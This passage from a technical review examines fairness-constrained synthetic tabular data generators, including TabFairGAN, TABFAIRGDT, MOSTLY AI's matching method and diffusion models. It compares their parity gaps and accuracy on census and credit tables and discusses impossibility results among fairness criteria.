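where the sum runs over every possible x. In the example with the relabelled women, this is (1 − 1/3) × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.27. The bracket describes real people, so no generator can change it. The generator controls only f. Parity in the synthetic table constrains neither f nor the bracket directly, because it compares incomes between synthetic men and synthetic women.

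The gap is zero if f ignores every column that differs between real men and real women. DECAF's cuts for demographic parity are meant to achieve this, but they greatly reduce accuracy. The gap can also be zero if the effects of several proxies happen to cancel out.

A classifier that does see sex can learn separate scores for men and women, so its average score for each sex depends on how x is distributed within that sex. If the synthetic table matches reality in that distribution, and the classifier learns the synthetic income rates accurately, its average scores for real men and women equal the two synthetic rates, which parity makes equal. In the last example, it would score part-time women at 0.5 and part-time men at 0, and both averages would be 0.60. The table with the randomised sex column doesn't meet the distribution condition because its synthetic women work full-time twice as often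 as real women do.

Even this kind of fairness holds only for one population. If the full-time rate among real women rose from 20% to 50%, the same classifier would give women an average score of 0.75 and men 0.60. *Synthetic Data* (2022) makes the general point that a predictor is fair only with respect to a particular distribution of the columns, and describes producing one fair table for a whole organisation as an open problem. Van Breugel and van der Schaar add that publishers often don't know where people will use their data.

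### How far the theory reaches

No table can stop someone from building a classifier that accepts only men, as Abroshan and colleagues point out. They argue that fair data should instead make fairness the by-product of accuracy, so that a user who simply wants good predictions ends up with fair ones. They prove a bound on how well this works. If the synthetic table has a parity gap of δ and the classifier is wrong on a share ε of synthetic rows, its predictions on those rows have a gap of at most

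δ + ε · [1/P(man) + 1/P(woman)]

With Adult's proportions, the bracket is about 4.5. A classifier with a typical error rate of 15% could therefore have a gap of up to 0.68 even if the data had none, and that limit is too high to be a useful guarantee. Lowering it to 0.05 would require an error rate of about 1%, which no classifier comes close to on Adult. Abroshan and colleagues acknowledge that the columns may not contain enough information for an accurate classifier.

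A further bound covers the step from synthetic data to real people. It adds a term that grows with the total variation distance between the synthetic and real tables, which is the share of rows that must change to turn one into the other. Removing a larger gap requires changing more rows, so the guarantee is weakest where the original bias is worst. In the four-row example, the classifier makes no errors on the synthetic table, and the entire failure comes from this step, with a fifth of the rows changed.

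They also built a generator, a GAN with a penalty that makes synthetic income harder to predict from sex. They trained logistic regressions on its versions of Adult, with the sex column included, and tested them on real people. The last column shows how much the average prediction changes when only the recorded sex is switched:

| Trained on | AUROC | Parity gap | Change when sex is switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
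| Real data | 0.885 | 0.187 | 0.065 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.001 | 0.846 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.005 | 0.833 | 0.022 | 0.153 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.009 | 0.827 | 0.025 | 0.217 |

Fairness transferred from the data to the classifier here. At high λ, the classifier's parity gap is close to zero, even though it relies on sex more than three times as heavily as a classifier trained on real data (last column). The most likely explanation is that it gives women a bonus that offsets the proxies favouring men, as did the classifier that scored part-time women at 0.5. Deleting the sex column before training would remove the bonus but leave the proxies.

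A logistic regression trained on the synthetic table was also less accurate than FairBatch, a method that trains a fair classifier on real data by sampling more often from the disadvantaged group.

### Parity at every threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and its user picks the threshold for a "yes". Lenders and employers change their thresholds, and at some of them two groups with equal average scores can still get "yes" at different rates. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023) designed the method in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* around this problem. Platzer is the co-founder who had promised fairness by design. He and his coauthors cite Eitan and colleagues and concede that a classifier trained on "naively fair" data can lack parity even when the data has it.

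Suppose men's chances of a high income are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, and women's between 0 and 0.2, so the averages are 0.4 and 0.1. A generator could close the gap by turning a random third of the low-earning women into high earners. Women's chances would then range from 0.33 to 0.47 and average 0.4. A classifier that learned these chances perfectly, with sex as an input, would select 25% of men and no women at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, it would select 75% of men and all women.

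Krchova and colleagues match the whole distribution of women's chances of a positive outcome to the men's. They first generate a synthetic table with no fairness constraint and train a classifier on it to estimate each person's chance. A linear function then adjusts the women's chances so that their distribution lines up with the men's at 100 evenly spaced points. In the invented example, the function is 0.2 + 2p, which raises the chance of the woman in the middle of the women's range from 0.1 to 0.4, the middle of the men's range. Finally, the method draws a new outcome for each woman using her new chance and leaves the men's rows unchanged.

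The fairness weight here mixes the old and new chances:

new chance = λ · matched chance + (1 − λ) · original chance

At λ = 0.5, the woman in the middle would have a 0.25 chance. Users can change λ, the protected attribute or the outcome without retraining the generator, and they don't need a causal graph.

The experiments used Adult and a 2001 Dutch census table of 60,420 people, in which about 63% of men and 33% of women had prestigious occupations. Krchova and colleagues made ten synthetic versions of each and tested four types of classifier on real people they had held out. They measured the parity gap at 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 and averaged its size. These are the results for XGBoost:

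| Trained on | Adult, gap | Adult, AUROC | Dutch, gap | Dutch, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.198 | 0.929 | 0.289 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.911 | 0.142 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.018 | 0.862 |

Full correction removed more than 90% of the gap in both tables, and the other classifiers gave similar results. The reduction was almost proportional to λ, so setting λ to 0.5 roughly halves the gap. No GAN described so far allows this kind of control. Averaging over thresholds makes the gaps look slightly smaller, because at extreme thresholds the classifier selects nearly everyone or nearly no one, which leaves little room for a gap. But the standard deviation across thresholds and runs was only about 0.01 at λ = 1, so large gaps at particular thresholds must have been rare.

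AUROC fell by 4.0 points on Adult and 5.1 on the Dutch table. Krchova and colleagues report a maximum loss of 5 points, but in their results a random forest's AUROC on the Dutch table fell from 0.892 to 0.831, or 6.1 points.

### The price of the correction

Krchova and two colleagues all worked for MOSTLY AI and used its generator, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They also chose favourable conditions. They say that fairness carries over only if the generator reproduces the real distribution and the classifier predicts the outcome about as well as the model used for the correction. All four of their classifiers are strong ensembles of decision trees. They didn't test a logistic regression or a single shallow tree, which showed large gaps with FairGAN and TabFairGAN.

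The method changes only the women's outcomes, so every proxy for sex stays in the table. Anyone who uses the table to predict another column, such as occupation, gets the original bias unless they correct that column too. Raising the women's rate to the men's also increases the total number of positive outcomes. In Adult, the share of high earners would rise from about 24% to 30%, which is a problem if the outcome is a job or a loan in limited supply. Krchova and colleagues mention the alternatives of lowering the men's scores or moving both groups toward a middle value.

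A classifier trained on the corrected table also learns to score a woman higher than a man with the same education, job and hours. It can do this only if its inputs include or reveal a person's sex. Krchova and colleagues report removing two redundant or unhelpful columns from Adult, and sex isn't one of them, so their classifiers presumably used it. By Xu and Zhang's definition, that is disparate treatment. An employer who drops the sex column to avoid it may bring back part of the gap, depending on how well the remaining columns reveal sex.

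## Comparisons with balancing, decision trees and diffusion models (2024 to 2026)

Nearly every generator described so far has a published score on Adult, but the methods can't be ranked by those scores. FairGAN's fidelity score was a Euclidean distance between row probabilities, while CFGAN's was a χ² distance on a table cut down to 11 two-valued columns. The classifiers range from a shallow decision tree to XGBoost, and the test sets also differ. Some papers emphasise the parity gap in the generated table and others the gap in a classifier's predictions, and these two gaps differed widely for TabFairGAN on COMPAS.

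### One method in three benchmarks

Side-by-side tests of these methods help, but the results still depend on the benchmark. Three studies reran TabFairGAN on the Adult dataset, using a strong classifier that combines many decision trees and testing on real people's records. They are *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024); *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which labels it "FairTGAN"; and *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025), which compares it with a new method.

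| | AUROC, real data | AUROC, TabFairGAN | Parity, real data | Parity, TabFairGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 study, XGBoost | 0.798 | 0.626 | gap 0.178 | gap 0.123 |
| Yang and colleagues, CatBoost | 0.928 | 0.881 | ratio 0.309 | ratio 0.554 |
| Panagiotou and colleagues, LightGBM | 0.926 | 0.830 | gap 0.178 | gap 0.043 |

The AUROC of 0.798 looks too low for XGBoost. The 2024 study probably calculated it from the classifier's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores, which would make it the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Combined with the reported accuracy of 86.8%, this would mean that the classifier correctly identified 66% of high earners and 94% of low earners, which is plausible.

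By the same arithmetic, TabFairGAN's 0.626 means that the classifier labels about 61% of people as high earners. Its accuracy was 53.9%, far below the 75% it would get by always predicting "low". That run produced a bad table, whereas Vero and colleagues got 79.8% accuracy from TabFairGAN on the same data.

Yang and colleagues report the parity ratio, which is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity. As with the four-fifths rule, this ratio can rank datasets differently from the difference between the two rates. Panagiotou and colleagues used the Dutch census and KDD Census, a table of American incomes. The difference between groups in recorded outcomes is about four times larger in the Dutch census, but the ratio is worse in KDD Census (0.25, compared with 0.52 in the Dutch data).

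Two benchmarks can also use the same table with different protected attributes. For Bank Marketing, Yang and colleagues use age, split at 25, while Panagiotou and colleagues use marital status.

### Adding rows to the real table

A simpler approach than replacing the whole table with a fair generator's output is to keep every real row and add synthetic ones where a group or an outcome is scarce. The 2024 study compared four rules for deciding how many rows to add. With Adult's proportions, 1,000 people include 464 low-earning men, 211 high-earning men, 288 low-earning women and 37 high-earning women. The first two columns of the table below are calculated from those counts, and the others show the study's results when CART, a decision-tree generator, generated the new rows.

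| Rule | Rows added per 1,000 | Gap in the new table | Gap in predictions | True positive gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added rows | 0 | 0.20 | 0.178 | 0.059 | 86.8% |
| Equal numbers of high and low earners within each sex | 504 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.076 | 83.6% |
| All four cells equal | 856 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.048 | 83.6% |
| As many women as men | 350 | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.065 | 85.6% |
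| Same share of high earners among women as among men | 94 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 85.7% |

The last rule, which matches the smaller group's outcome ratio to the larger group's, adds the fewest rows and narrows the parity gap the most. The training table then has no gap, but two-thirds of the original gap remains in the predictions even though the classifier didn't see sex, so parity in the data again failed to carry over. The true positive gap nearly doubled, as it tended to do when classifiers trained on FairGAN's data.

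The study tried generating data with CART, a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, CTGAN, a VAE for tables, and SMOTE, which creates rows by interpolating between similar real ones. CART did best in most cases. It took 1.3 seconds to fit Adult and produce 10,000 rows, compared with 188 seconds for TabFairGAN.

TabFairGAN did poorly on the other tables too. On German credit, its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. On the Dutch census, it left a parity gap of 0.184, compared with 0.189 for real data, while the ratio rule with CART left a gap of 0.155 at slightly higher accuracy. But this comparison favours balancing, because the augmented table still contains all the real rows, so an organisation that wants to publish data without exposing anyone's record can't use that table.

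CART also worked with very small groups. When Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi split Adult by both sex and race, fewer than 200 rows described high-earning women who weren't white. The ratio rule with CART still cut the parity gap from 0.221 to 0.163 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

### When balancing should help

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, worked out why balancing changes a classifier that can't see the protected attribute. They considered an ideal classifier and perfect synthetic rows. Suppose new high-earning women bring women's rate of high income up to men's, as the ratio rule does. For a person with features x, the log-odds of a high income (the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no") then rise by

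log(1 + (OR − 1) · ω(x))

Here OR is the men's odds of a high income divided by the women's, and ω(x) is the share of women among high earners with features x. In Adult, OR is about 3.5. If every high earner with some set of features is a woman, a predicted chance of 25% rises to 54%, enough to change the predicted class. If none are women, as with husbands, the predicted chance stays the same. The rule therefore works through proxies, because it raises the predicted chance for people whose records look like those of high-earning women.

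Ma and colleagues prove that balancing narrows the gap in true positive rates under certain conditions. One is that the disadvantaged group's rate must not overtake the other group's. The larger gap in the 2024 study may mean that women's rate overtook men's, though CART's rows were also imperfect.

By contrast, adding women without changing their rate of high income raises the predicted chance of high income only for records where women are more likely than men to be high earners. It lowers the chance where women are less likely. In Adult, men are usually more likely to be high earners than women with the same record, so making the groups equal in size can make the classifier predict high income less often.

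Ma and colleagues conclude that exact balance does not necessarily give the best trade-off. Their procedure, ACASA, tries adding different numbers of new rows to each cell. It then uses real validation data to pick the combination with the smallest estimated true positive gap, subject to a limit on accuracy loss.

### A generator made of decision trees

TABFAIRGDT produces a complete synthetic table using only decision trees. It generates the columns one after another, fitting a tree for each column that predicts it from the earlier ones. Each leaf stores how often the different values occur there. To fill in a new row, the method follows the row's existing values down to a leaf and draws the next value from that leaf's frequencies. It generates sex after the other descriptive columns, and income last.

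The fairness step changes only the income tree, which doesn't use sex. It works as follows:

- Each leaf predicts "high" or "low" according to its majority.
- For each leaf, the method calculates how much flipping the prediction would change the tree's parity gap and its accuracy.
- It selects leaves that narrow the gap at the least cost in accuracy, until the tree's predictions have no gap.
- In each selected leaf, it replaces the probability p of a high income with (1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p).

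With λ = 0.3, the share of people with high incomes in a leaf drops from 80% to 62%. With λ = 1, this formula gives 20%, although the paper's worked example gives zero.

The change to a selected leaf applies equally to men and women, so this step alters the relation between income and the other columns, which is what a classifier without the sex column learns. But it doesn't guarantee parity, because the search stops when the tree's yes-or-no predictions show no gap between men and women, whereas the generated incomes are drawn at random from the leaves' probabilities. Men may still be concentrated in leaves with a 40% chance of high income and women in leaves with a 5% chance, even though the tree predicts low income for both.

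Panagiotou and colleagues tested the method on six tables, including two built from American Community Survey (ACS) data for Utah and Alabama. They split each table three ways, trained LightGBM without the protected attribute on the synthetic rows, and tested it on the held-out third. Each cell gives the parity gap in the predictions, followed by the AUROC:

| | Adult | Dutch | Bank | KDD | Utah | Alabama |
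| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.178 / 0.926 | 0.188 / 0.896 | 0.038 / 0.931 | 0.046 / 0.948 | 0.196 / 0.889 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| TABFAIRGDT | 0.078 / 0.906 | 0.062 / 0.873 | 0.025 / 0.919 | 0.020 / 0.935 | 0.128 / 0.870 | 0.066 / 0.844 |
| TabularARGN | 0.071 / 0.901 | 0.144 / 0.887 | 0.019 / 0.911 | 0.035 / 0.934 | 0.136 / 0.874 | 0.038 / 0.838 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.043 / 0.830 | 0.163 / 0.883 | 0.071 / 0.716 | 0.181 / 0.827 | 0.086 / 0.840 | 0.025 / 0.822 |

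TABFAIRGDT cut the gap by 48% on average and lost less than 2% of AUROC. It was also the most consistent method. On the Dutch table, no other method came close to its reduction without losing far more AUROC.

TabularARGN, MOSTLY AI's generator, uses the company's method of matching women's chances of a positive outcome to men's. Krchova and colleagues reported a gap of 0.018 for that method on a Dutch census table, but here it left a gap of 0.144. The missing protected attribute probably explains much of the difference, since matching by sex works best when the classifier can tell who is a woman.

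Panagiotou and colleagues report a misleading average for TabFairGAN. They say that their averages leave out the tables on which a method failed, and the figures for the other methods fit that rule. But TabFairGAN's average, a 26% increase in the gap, matches the published scores only if it includes the failures on Bank and KDD. On the other four tables, TabFairGAN cut the gap by 56% and TABFAIRGDT cut it by 50%, but TabFairGAN lost more AUROC, about 5% compared with 2%.

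The settings may also have contributed to the failures. Panagiotou and colleagues set λ to 1 for every method to get the fairest results. TabFairGAN's λ has no natural maximum, and its designers had used values from 0.5 to 2.5 depending on the table. On KDD, a predicted gap of 0.181 means that the classifier labelled at least 18% of one group high earners, about twice the real rate of 9.5% among men. The penalty may therefore have pushed the generator past parity.

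TABFAIRGDT has a clearer lead in fidelity. Panagiotou and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones and measured its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.54 for TABFAIRGDT, 0.60 for TabularARGN and 0.83 for TabFairGAN. On the Adult dataset, TabFairGAN and TabularARGN also produced male wives and female husbands. TABFAIRGDT didn't, because it chooses sex last, to fit the rest of the record. However, as with Krchova and colleagues' method, the correction covers only the outcome column.

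On a table of 10 columns and 10,000 rows, TABFAIRGDT took about one second on a CPU, while TabularARGN took 11 seconds and TabFairGAN 72 on a GPU. The GPU times are short for a single run but add up when trying many values of λ. TABFAIRGDT's decision trees lose part of their advantage on wide tables because they must generate the columns in sequence. With 500 columns and 50,000 rows, TABFAIRGDT needed 18 minutes and TabularARGN 49.

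### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model on a table, one adds random noise to the numbers and randomly swaps the categories, step by step, until nothing of the original row is left. A neural network learns to reverse each step, and new rows come from running it on pure noise. The network can also take a condition c, such as "high income", and a method called classifier-free guidance controls how strongly the condition counts:

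estimated noise = ε(x) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here ε(x) is the network's estimate without the condition, ε(x, c) is its estimate with it, and w is the guidance weight.

Yang and colleagues use income as the main condition and add weaker guidance from the protected attributes. A threshold turns this guidance off when it would move a row too far from the income condition. When generating rows, they draw incomes in their real proportions and draw sex separately, with men and women equally likely. This removes almost all of the link between sex and income in the generated table. FairGAN+ draws the two separately for the same reason, but keeps the real proportions of men and women.

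They trained CatBoost on the output for three tables, using half of each table to train the generator and a quarter for testing. The column error is the average mismatch between real and synthetic columns, compared one at a time. TabSyn is a diffusion model with no fairness constraint, and Fair Class Balancing is an oversampling method based on SMOTE.

| | Parity ratio, Adult | Parity ratio, Bank | Parity ratio, COMPAS | Mean AUROC | Mean column error |
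| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.309 | 0.402 | 0.675 | 0.891 | – |
| TabSyn | 0.281 | 0.336 | 0.697 | 0.860 | 1.5% |
| Fair Class Balancing | 0.286 | 0.719 | 0.675 | 0.864 | 6.0% |
| TabFairGAN | 0.554 | 0.338 | 0.448 | 0.816 | 4.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.710 | 0.800 | 0.847 | 11.9% |

The diffusion model was the only one that improved the ratio substantially on all three tables. On Adult it did no better than TabFairGAN, and its ratio of 0.543 is well short of four-fifths. TabFairGAN's ratio was worse than that of the real data on Bank and COMPAS, but it reproduced individual columns far more accurately than the diffusion model did. Some of the diffusion model's column error is by design, because the model makes men and women equally common.

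Yang and colleagues also tested partial balancing on a scale from 0 to 10, scoring each level as half the AUROC plus a quarter each of the parity ratio and the equalized odds ratio. The best level was 10 for Adult and Bank and 9 for COMPAS. A user who cared more about accuracy might well weight the score differently and choose a lower level.

### FairDiffuseVQVAE

Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, argue that a fairness penalty shouldn't compete with realism during training. They first train an autoencoder, without a fairness term, to turn each row into eight codes, each chosen from a fixed list of 1,024, and to rebuild the row from the codes and the person's sex. A diffusion model, also conditioned on sex, then learns to refine the rebuilt rows. To generate a table, the method picks codes at random, draws men and women with equal probability, and refines the resulting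 rows.

The equal draw does not give demographic parity, although Nagesh and colleagues say it does so "by construction". Drawing 500 men and 500 women from an accurate model of Adult gives about 156 high-earning men and 57 high-earning women, which is the original gap of 0.20. The equal draw has the same effect as the rule that adds women until there are as many as men. Any narrowing of the gap must come from something else, such as the random codes or inaccuracies in the model. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee.

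FairDiffuseVQVAE's claimed improvement over earlier work is also wrong. The paper describes its mean parity ratio of 0.702 and mean equalized odds ratio of 0.686 as 47% and 100% better than those of "FairTabDDPM", its name for Yang and colleagues' model. However, most of the scores in the FairTabDDPM row of its table are identical to those of TabDDPM, a diffusion model without a fairness constraint. Yang and colleagues published averages of 0.684 and 0.714 for their model. By those figures, FairDiffuseVQVAE has almost the same parity ratio, a slightly worse equalized odds ratio and a lower mean AUROC (0.708, compared with 0.847).

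Nagesh and colleagues copied the competitors' scores from earlier papers rather than rerunning the methods. They also split the tables differently and used weaker classifiers, so even this corrected comparison is rough. The standard deviation of their parity ratio across training runs was 0.11 to 0.24, depending on the table.

Their fidelity claim has a similar problem. They report an error of 0.034 on pairs of columns, the lowest of any method, but an error of 0.194 on single columns, the highest in their comparison. Every other method has a larger error on pairs than on single columns. This is normal, because a synthetic table with the wrong share of husbands will usually also have the wrong shares of husbands combined with other categories. The 0.034 figure probably comes from a different calculation.

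TabFairGAN was competitive in these benchmarks on Adult and on the two American Community Survey tables, mainly for users who will accept a lower AUROC for a smaller fairness gap. It did badly on Bank and KDD, where positive outcomes were rare, and on German credit, which has 1,000 rows. None of the benchmarks reran FairGAN, FairGAN+, CFGAN or DECAF, so they don't show how GANs as a class compare with trees or diffusion models.

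### Equal quality for every group

All these methods treat a change to the data as an improvement. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, object that this changes the purpose of synthetic data, which is to estimate the real distribution. A generator that removes a link between sex and income is trained to learn a different distribution. They propose calling a generator fair when its imperfections harm every group equally.

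To test this, one trains a classifier on real rows and another on synthetic rows, then measures how much utility each group loses from the switch. The generator passes if no two groups' losses differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A perfect copy of the real table always passes, because no group loses anything. The same test works with other measures, such as the distance between a group's real and synthetic rows.

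Andrey and colleagues ran it on about 490,000 census records of Black and white Americans from five states, with roughly ten white people for every Black person. They used generators that model the table as a network of linked columns. The table shows the average distance between real and synthetic pairs of columns, multiplied by 100, for one of these generators, AIM, without added privacy noise:

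| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model for everyone | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| One model per group | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |

The single model was more than three times as inaccurate for Black people. Small groups provide fewer rows to learn from, and a model whose structure is fitted to the majority may miss patterns specific to the minority. Training a separate model for each group reduced the errors and removed most of the disparity.

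That remedy isn't reliable, though. With MST, a simpler generator, separate models doubled the AUROC loss for Black men, from 8.0 to 16.2 points, even though their rows became more realistic. Noise added for privacy also distorts small groups more than large ones. Under the strictest privacy guarantee, separate models did little for Black people's rows with AIM and MST, but cut the error by roughly 30% with a third generator, PrivBayes. Andrey and colleagues tested no GANs, VAEs or diffusion models.

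Defenders of fair data can reply that this criterion assumes the real data are sound. A perfect copy of Adult passes the test and keeps the whole 20-point gap. If a lender's records contain refusals caused by prejudice, an accurate generator passes them on to everyone who uses its table. In DECAF's credit experiment, the researchers added the bias themselves, and correcting the data made classifiers better at predicting the original, unbiased decisions. Nagesh and colleagues similarly argue that a classifier which can no longer exploit bias should score lower on biased labels, and they call this the "correct" behaviour.

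The reply is stronger for tables of approvals or risk scores, which record judgements that may have been unfair, than for Adult, which records what people earned. Women may have earned less because of discrimination, but a classifier that gets their incomes wrong is still inaccurate. A table in which 30% of women are high earners would also mislead anyone who used it to study the pay gap.

Andrey and colleagues suggest that people who want a fair classifier should use a learning method designed for that purpose. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on synthetic tables with privacy guarantees, offers some support. On data with deliberately added bias, a rule that adjusts a trained classifier's uncertain decisions often brought gaps between groups close to zero, with utility losses from a few points to just over ten. Learning a fair representation also achieved parity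 but lost the most utility. The main argument for correcting the data instead is that a publisher can't make users of a released table apply such a rule.

A publisher could combine the two aims by correcting the outcome column and then checking that the remaining columns are equally accurate for every group. The benchmarks' main results give AUROC for all groups combined, so a fair generator could have a small parity gap while describing Black women much less accurately than white men.

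## Whether several fairness constraints can hold together

Someone who trains a hiring or lending classifier on a fair table may want equal selection rates, equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for every group. The results so far suggest that these aims conflict. On Adult, the parity version of FairFinGAN nearly closed the parity gap for logistic regression but made the gap in true positive rates six times larger. Part of the conflict is arithmetic and applies to any classifier, whatever its training data.

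### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the classifier's true positive rate for that group and FPR its false positive rate. The share of the group that the classifier selects is

p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same for both groups. Subtracting the women's selection rate from the men's leaves

parity gap = (TPR − FPR) · (p1 − p0)

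where p1 is the men's base rate and p0 the women's. In Adult these are about 30.4% and 10.9%. A classifier that finds 60% of high earners and wrongly selects 7% of low earners, equally for both sexes, therefore has a parity gap of 0.53 × 0.195, or about 0.10. It selects 23% of men and 13% of women, a ratio of 0.55, which fails the four-fifths rule. The adversarially debiased classifier of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, which came close to equalized odds on Adult, had a parity gap of 0.100.

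The gap is zero only if the base rates match or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier predicts high income for low earners as often as for high earners, so its predictions carry no information about income. This happens when it guesses at random or always predicts "low". A classifier can therefore score well on both measures because it predicts income poorly.

Parity and equal opportunity can hold together, because equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. A classifier could select 25% of each sex and find 60% of the high earners in each. But it would then have to select 10% of low-earning men and 21% of low-earning women, so its false positive rates would differ.

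### Predictions that mean the same thing

Another possible fairness constraint is predictive parity, which requires each group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct. Predictive parity was central to the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica objected that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the high-risk label was correct equally often for both races.

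Both could be right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. PPV is p · TPR divided by the selection rate, and rearranging that gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), are 1.04 and 0.64. If PPV and TPR are each equal across the two groups, the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If both are 65%, it is 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about seven weeks more on average than their white counterparts.

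The same conflict appears in the debiasing experiment on Adult. Before debiasing, 75% of the men and 73% of the women predicted to have high incomes actually had them, according to the published counts. Afterwards, when the error rates were nearly equal, the figures were 78% for men and 51% for women. Demographic parity also conflicts with predictive parity. If a classifier selects 20% of each sex, at most 55% of the selected women can be high earners, because only 10.9% of all women are.

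Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. They ask for three things:

- Calibration: among people in a group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% should have the positive outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive outcome should have the same average score in both groups.
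- Balance for the negative class: the same should hold for people with the negative outcome.

The conflict takes only a few lines to derive. Let y be the average score of people with the positive outcome and x the average of the others. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so p · y + (1 − p) · x = p, which means

x = p/(1 − p) · (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only under perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone that rate as their score satisfies all three conditions. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

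### Synthetic labels and real labels

A fair generator can remove this conflict, but only in the synthetic data. If the synthetic men and women have the same base rate, an imperfect but useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity when tested on synthetic rows.

The conflict returns when the classifier is tested against real labels. Suppose a generator changes only the income column, raising the women's rate of high income to the men's 30.4%. Suppose also that a classifier trained on this table correctly selects 60% of the synthetic high earners of each sex and wrongly selects 7% of the low earners, so it selects 23% of each sex. The other columns are unchanged, so it also selects 23% of real women, and parity carries over. But only 10.9% of real women are high earners. Even if the classifier found all of them, it would wrongly select about 14% of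 low-earning women, and fewer than half of its positive predictions for women would be right.

Calibration fails in the same way. In the earlier invented example, the method of Krchova and colleagues raised one woman's probability of a positive outcome from 0.1 to 0.4. A classifier that learns these new probabilities is calibrated to the synthetic table but predicts four times her real probability.

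Where past decisions were prejudiced, as in DECAF's credit experiment, a classifier that disagrees with the recorded labels can be closer to the truth. Correct labels remove the conflict between fairness constraints only if base rates are also equal across groups.

### How much a tolerance allows

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few users need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if their conditions nearly hold, the data must be close to one of the two exceptions. Their theorem doesn't quantify how close, so it leaves open what a tolerance of five percentage points would allow.

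Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tried to answer that. They first let the false positive rate, the false negative rate (FNR, one minus the true positive rate) and the accuracy each differ between groups by up to γ. If the base rates differ by d and the error rates are equal, the accuracies differ by d · (FPR − FNR). Slack in the error rates can offset up to γ of that difference, and the accuracies themselves may differ by another γ. The condition is therefore

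|FPR − FNR| ≤ 2γ/d

The condition holds when the FPR and FNR differ by at most 2γ/d. Of all possible pairs of the two rates, a share of 4γ/d − 4γ²/d² meets this limit. For Adult, where d = 0.195, a tolerance of γ = 0.05 gives a limit of 0.51, which 76% of pairs meet. The classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 7% also meets it, since its FNR is 40% and the two error rates differ by 0.33.

Bell and colleagues found no simple formula when they replaced accuracy with PPV, so they counted solutions on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.05, solutions were plentiful as long as the base rates differed by less than about 0.2. There were also more solutions when base rates were near 50%. For example, groups at 40% and 50% had more solutions than groups at 10% and 20%.

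They then looked for solutions in five real datasets. For each outcome, an optimizer tried to select a given share of the people, with 30% of its selections wrong, so that FPR, FNR and PPV were nearly equal across groups. It succeeded for at least one share in 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute. These four show the range:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Shares selected that worked |
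| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian maths exam, rural and urban | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian German exam, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | none |

Adult's rates of 30% and 11% are close to those of the German exam, which failed. The optimizer also knew the true outcomes, so the 29 successes show that a fair selection exists, but not that a classifier could find it from the other columns. Bell and colleagues leave that as the next step.

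Their three conditions also leave out demographic parity, which most fair generators enforce. In the debiasing experiment, the ordinary classifier came fairly close to meeting the three conditions on Adult before any correction, with gaps of 0.08 in TPR, 0.07 in FPR and 0.02 in PPV, but it selected 25% of men and 8% of women.

How close can parity and equalized odds come on Adult? This is a rough calculation of what a tolerance of 0.05 would allow, not a published result. When the error rates differ between the sexes, the parity gap becomes

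(p1 − p0)(TPR1 − FPR1) + p0(TPR1 − TPR0) + (1 − p0)(FPR1 − FPR0)

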